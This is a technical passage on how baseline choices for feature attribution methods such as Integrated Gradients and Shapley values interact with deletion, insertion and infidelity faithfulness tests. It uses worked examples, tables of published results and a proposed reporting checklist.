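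The average baseline may also contribute, because a feature that has just become inactive scores only $-w_j\mu_j$, which is small if the feature is rarely active. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided using the original sentence as the baseline because the scores would then be proportional to the changes in activation, making the test circular. But the original sentence is the natural baseline for an analyst who wants to know how a deletion affected the output.

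## Whether faithfulness tests can settle the choice of baseline

A deletion test has to replace the tokens it removes with something, and that replacement is itself a baseline. A test that uses mask tokens ranks tokens by the effect of masking them, which gives an advantage to scores computed with a mask baseline. An analyst who, for lack of a principled choice, tries several baselines and keeps the one whose scores do best on the test may therefore be choosing the one that matches the test's replacement.

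### A test that picks its own baseline

A deletion test replaces features in order of score, highest first, and a faster fall in the output counts as better. The additive model $f=x_1+x_2$ has an output of 5 for the input $(3,2)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, IG and the Shapley value both give scores of 3 and 2, so the test replaces feature 1 first. With baseline $(2,0)$, the scores are 1 and 2, so the test replaces feature 2 first.

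| Replacement values in the test | Outputs with baseline (0, 0) | Outputs with baseline (2, 0) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 3, 0 | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 3, 2 | (2, 0) |

For any additive model, no baseline does better on a faithfulness test than the one whose values the test uses to replace removed features. Attributions from that baseline equal the drops in output that the test measures, so removing the features with the highest attributions first makes the output fall fastest. Another baseline can tie if it ranks the features in the same order.

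When tokens interact, the baseline that matches the deletion test can score worse than another baseline. Suppose the output is 1.2 if token C is present, plus 2 if tokens A and B are both present. The Shapley values are 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C. Removing tokens from highest value to lowest, C first and then A and B, gives outputs of 2, 0 and 0. Removing A first, then C and B, gives 1.2, 0 and 0, which scores better because the output drops more after the first removal. Another baseline could happen to rank the tokens in this second order, so its better score would not show that it represents missing tokens better.

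### How the replacement decides which method wins

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier, using 11 ways to replace pixels, including fixed colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods on the deletion test depended heavily on the replacement. Rankings were similarly unstable on a vision transformer.

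Picard and colleagues also prove that the best method for a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$, can depend on how the test perturbs features. If the test sets features to zero, the best order ranks them by $w_ix_i$. Input times gradient and IG with a zero baseline both give this order. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, they claim that the best order ranks features by the gradient $w_i$, largest first.

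The second result has the wrong sign. The noise averages 1/2, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the expected output by $w_i/2$. With weights of 2 and 1, disturbing the feature with the larger weight first raises the expected output by 1 after one step and 1.5 after both, while the opposite order raises it by 0.5 and then 1.5. The output therefore stays lowest when the smallest weights come first, and the gradient order is the worst possible. The main conclusion still holds, because the best order differs between the two tests even after this correction.

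Rankings were more stable on the insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced input, for ResNet50, though less so for the vision transformer. But Picard and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images more like it. They argue that insertion favours methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. Agreement between different replacements may therefore reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this also gave unstable rankings.

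A good replacement should remove information without making the input unfamiliar to the model, and none of the usual replacements did both. ResNet50 even made confident predictions for some images made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues optimise an image for each model until the activations before its last layer are close to zero. This balanced the two requirements better, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct, because there was no known correct ranking to compare it with.

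### Text unlike the training data

The earlier concern about validity also applies to deletion tests on text, where the output may change because the altered text looks strange rather than because information is missing. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that this ambiguity doesn't exist for one trained model, since the replacement did change the output. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but its output on unfamiliar text can depend largely on random initial weights and training settings.

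They give the example of a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, so the word's score is its own output minus the mask's output. If the training data contain no masks, they don't determine what the mask's output should be. Suppose a word has a logit of 0.5 in two training runs, but the mask has a logit of 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. The word's score is then +0.3 in the first run and −0.3 in the second. A deletion test that uses masks has the same problem.

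Hase and colleagues recommend training on masked inputs, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six text datasets. An analyst who has to explain a finished model can't do this, because the extra training would change the model.

### Replacing tokens with plausible ones

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, leave the model unchanged and make the replacements more natural. They use a second language model, the editor, to replace the important words with new ones. The editor learns to reproduce a text from its label and a copy in which 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens are masked.

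The test then works as follows:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens of a text by how much they favour the predicted label over the second most likely one.
2. The test masks the top 10 per cent and asks the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the second label.
3. If the prediction doesn't change, the test masks another 10 per cent and tries again, up to 50 per cent.

A better attribution method should need fewer masked tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one they fine-tuned on each classification task and an off-the-shelf one that follows instructions. They used three editors with 1.4 to 6 billion parameters.

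An altered text counted as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the original texts. For film-review sentences and the off-the-shelf model, 93 to 99 per cent of texts were out of distribution when words were replaced with mask tokens, 20 to 81 per cent when words were deleted, depending on the attribution method, and 1 to 11 per cent when the editors supplied the replacements. For the fine-tuned model, the figure was below 3 per cent with every type of replacement. This may be partly because fine-tuning can reduce a model's general knowledge of what normal text looks like, which would make it worse at detecting out-of-distribution text.

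The replacements ranked the attribution methods similarly with the fine-tuned model. With the off-the-shelf model, the three editors still agreed, but masks, deletion and other simple replacements gave quite different rankings. The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked across the three editors, where lower is better. "Gradient size" is the sum of the absolute values in a token's gradient.

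| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, off-the-shelf | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, off-the-shelf | AG News, fine-tuned | AG News, off-the-shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 41.2 | 30.6 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.5 |
| Input times gradient | 41.0 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Removing one token at a time | 35.2 | 41.1 | 33.3 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
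| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| Random order | 45.0 | 44.6 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 44.7 | 43.1 |

For the fine-tuned model, gradient size was clearly best on both sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. For the off-the-shelf model, removing one token at a time was narrowly best on SST-2, and input times gradient was best on IMDB. The gap between the best method and a random order was 11.5 points on SST-2 and 12.6 on IMDB for the fine-tuned model, but only 3.5 and 4.2 for the off-the-shelf model. On AG News, a set of news articles, no method consistently beat a random order for the off-the-shelf model.

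IG and KernelSHAP did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model, but the experiment may have put them at a disadvantage. IG used a zero baseline and only five steps, few enough that numerical errors can be large. To compare two labels, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh subtracted one label's scores from the other's, but for IG and KernelSHAP they first divided each label's scores by their Euclidean norm. Suppose two tokens score $(3,4)$ for one label and $(0,0.5)$ for the other. Plain subtraction gives $(3,3.5)$ and ranks the second token first. Dividing by the norms first gives $(0.6,0.8)-(0,1)=(0.6,-0.2)$, which reverses the ranking.

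Picard and colleagues object to generated replacements because these can restore the evidence that the test is meant to remove. For example, if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it and the snow is removed, a model that fills in the background will probably paint more snow. Asking the editor for a different label reduces this risk, but the test then measures how easily new words can make the text fit another label, not what happens when words are missing. The contrasting text that the editor writes is therefore also a baseline. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor might change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier.

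Their experiment compares methods, using one baseline for each. Running the same test on IG with several baselines would show which baseline best finds the words that an editor can use to change the label, but not which one best represents missing text.

### Keeping the best of many baselines

Some researchers build baseline selection into the attribution method. *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) proposes RPI, which integrates along a path from random attention scores to the model's actual ones. Each random baseline mixes the actual scores with noise. RPI draws 24 baselines, computes a list of token scores from each, and keeps the list that does best on the same metric the study reports.

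On film reviews with BERT, deleting the 20 per cent of tokens that RPI ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.622. The drop was 0.278 for plain IG and only 0.239 for RPI with a single random baseline, so RPI's advantage over IG came entirely from selection. When Barkan and colleagues applied the same selection to IG, the drop was 0.614.

The gains look much like those from picking the luckiest of several random attempts. Suppose the results for one text follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.239 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation is a value chosen to fit the data. The expected best result then closely matches the reported one:

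| Baselines drawn | Reported fall in probability | Expected best of that many draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The selected list shows that deleting those particular tokens lowers the probability by the measured amount. It doesn't show that the winning baseline represents absence well, that the sizes of the scores mean anything, or that RPI is better than methods that had only one attempt. In Barkan and colleagues' examples, the best list for one metric had different top words from the best list for another, so a single prediction can have several "best" explanations.

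Selecting among several lists of attributions doesn't guarantee the highest score either. For BERT on AG News, RPI, which makes such a selection, lowered the probability by 0.231. DecompX, which produces a single list by tracing each token's contribution through the layers, lowered it by 0.445.

If the aim is to find a set of tokens that does well on a metric, searching for one is more direct than choosing a baseline. Hase and colleagues did such a search, giving every method the same computing budget. Only one of their own search procedures consistently beat a random search, and LIME and IG did not. An analyst who still wants to choose a baseline by its test results should choose it on one set of texts and report the results on another. The reported results then don't benefit from luck in the selection, but the test can still favour a baseline that matches the value it uses to replace tokens.

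### Tests that state their question

Tests with planted shortcuts favoured mask baselines for BERT's logits. These tests have a correct answer that doesn't depend on a replacement value, but it covers only the planted tokens, in a model trained for the test.

Another way out is to state an intervention and test whether the scores predict its effect. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure of this kind by Yeh and colleagues, called infidelity. For tokens that are either present or removed, we can write it as

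$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i-\bigl(v(N)-v(N\setminus R)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $R$ is a randomly chosen set of tokens to remove. The first term is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the second is the actual fall.

For "not good", suppose the three possible removals are equally likely. The Shapley values of 0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not" give these predictions:

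| Removed | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.5 | −1 | 2.25 |
| "not" | −2 | −3.5 | 2.25 |
| both | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The infidelity is the average, 1.5. The best possible scores for these removals are 0 for "good" and −2.5 for "not". They make every prediction wrong by 1, so the infidelity is 1. This remaining error comes from the interaction. The measure therefore separates the error that better scores could remove from the error that any additive explanation must make.

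Infidelity still depends on which tokens the test removes and what it puts in their place, but these choices are now part of the question the explanation is meant to answer. The test should use masks if the question is about the effect of masking, or replace "France" with "Italy" if it is about the effect of that change. The purpose of the explanation then determines the baseline, and the test measures how well the scores serve that purpose.

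If no single intervention is of interest, the analyst can compute the scores with several baselines and test each set of scores with several replacements. A baseline that performs best with every replacement has a real advantage on these tests. If each baseline performs best only when the test uses its values as replacements, as in the two-feature example, the results give no basis for choosing between them. The analyst should also report which tokens keep their sign and approximate rank across baselines, since conclusions about those tokens depend less on the choice of baseline.

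### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey argue that baseline dependence is a failure only if researchers do not state their baseline or present their scores as the only correct ones. Their 2026 survey proposes ten items for studies to report. Most of these bear on the baseline or on additivity:

| Item | What to report | Relevance here |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output to explain | Tokens may interact in the probability but not in the logit |
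| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any grouping | A group's score can include the interactions inside it |
| R3 | The baseline or distribution of baselines | Sets the comparison |
| R4 | The value function or distribution of altered inputs | Defines what absence means |
| R5 | The path and number of steps, or the sampling method | Determines which altered inputs affect the scores |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies | Covers completeness and the additivity axiom, but not whether the model is additive |
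| R7 | Approximation error and random variation | Reveals errors near a zero baseline |
| R8 | Whether scores change when the weights or training labels are random | Little direct relevance |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Tests additivity if the study uses infidelity |
| R10 | Known failure modes that may apply | Includes baseline sensitivity, but has no entry for interactions |

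The checklist doesn't require studies to report how much of the output comes from interactions. Adding the $R^2$ of the best additive surrogate on randomly masked inputs would fill this gap. A study can also satisfy R9 with a deletion test, which checks only the order of the scores.

It also doesn't cover the replacement value used in the faithfulness test, even though the survey warns that insertion and deletion results depend strongly on it. One of the survey's examples of a complete report describes IG on an image classifier with a blurred baseline and gives an insertion score of 0.74, but doesn't state what replaced the missing pixels in the test. If the test also used a blurred image, the score could partly reflect that match.
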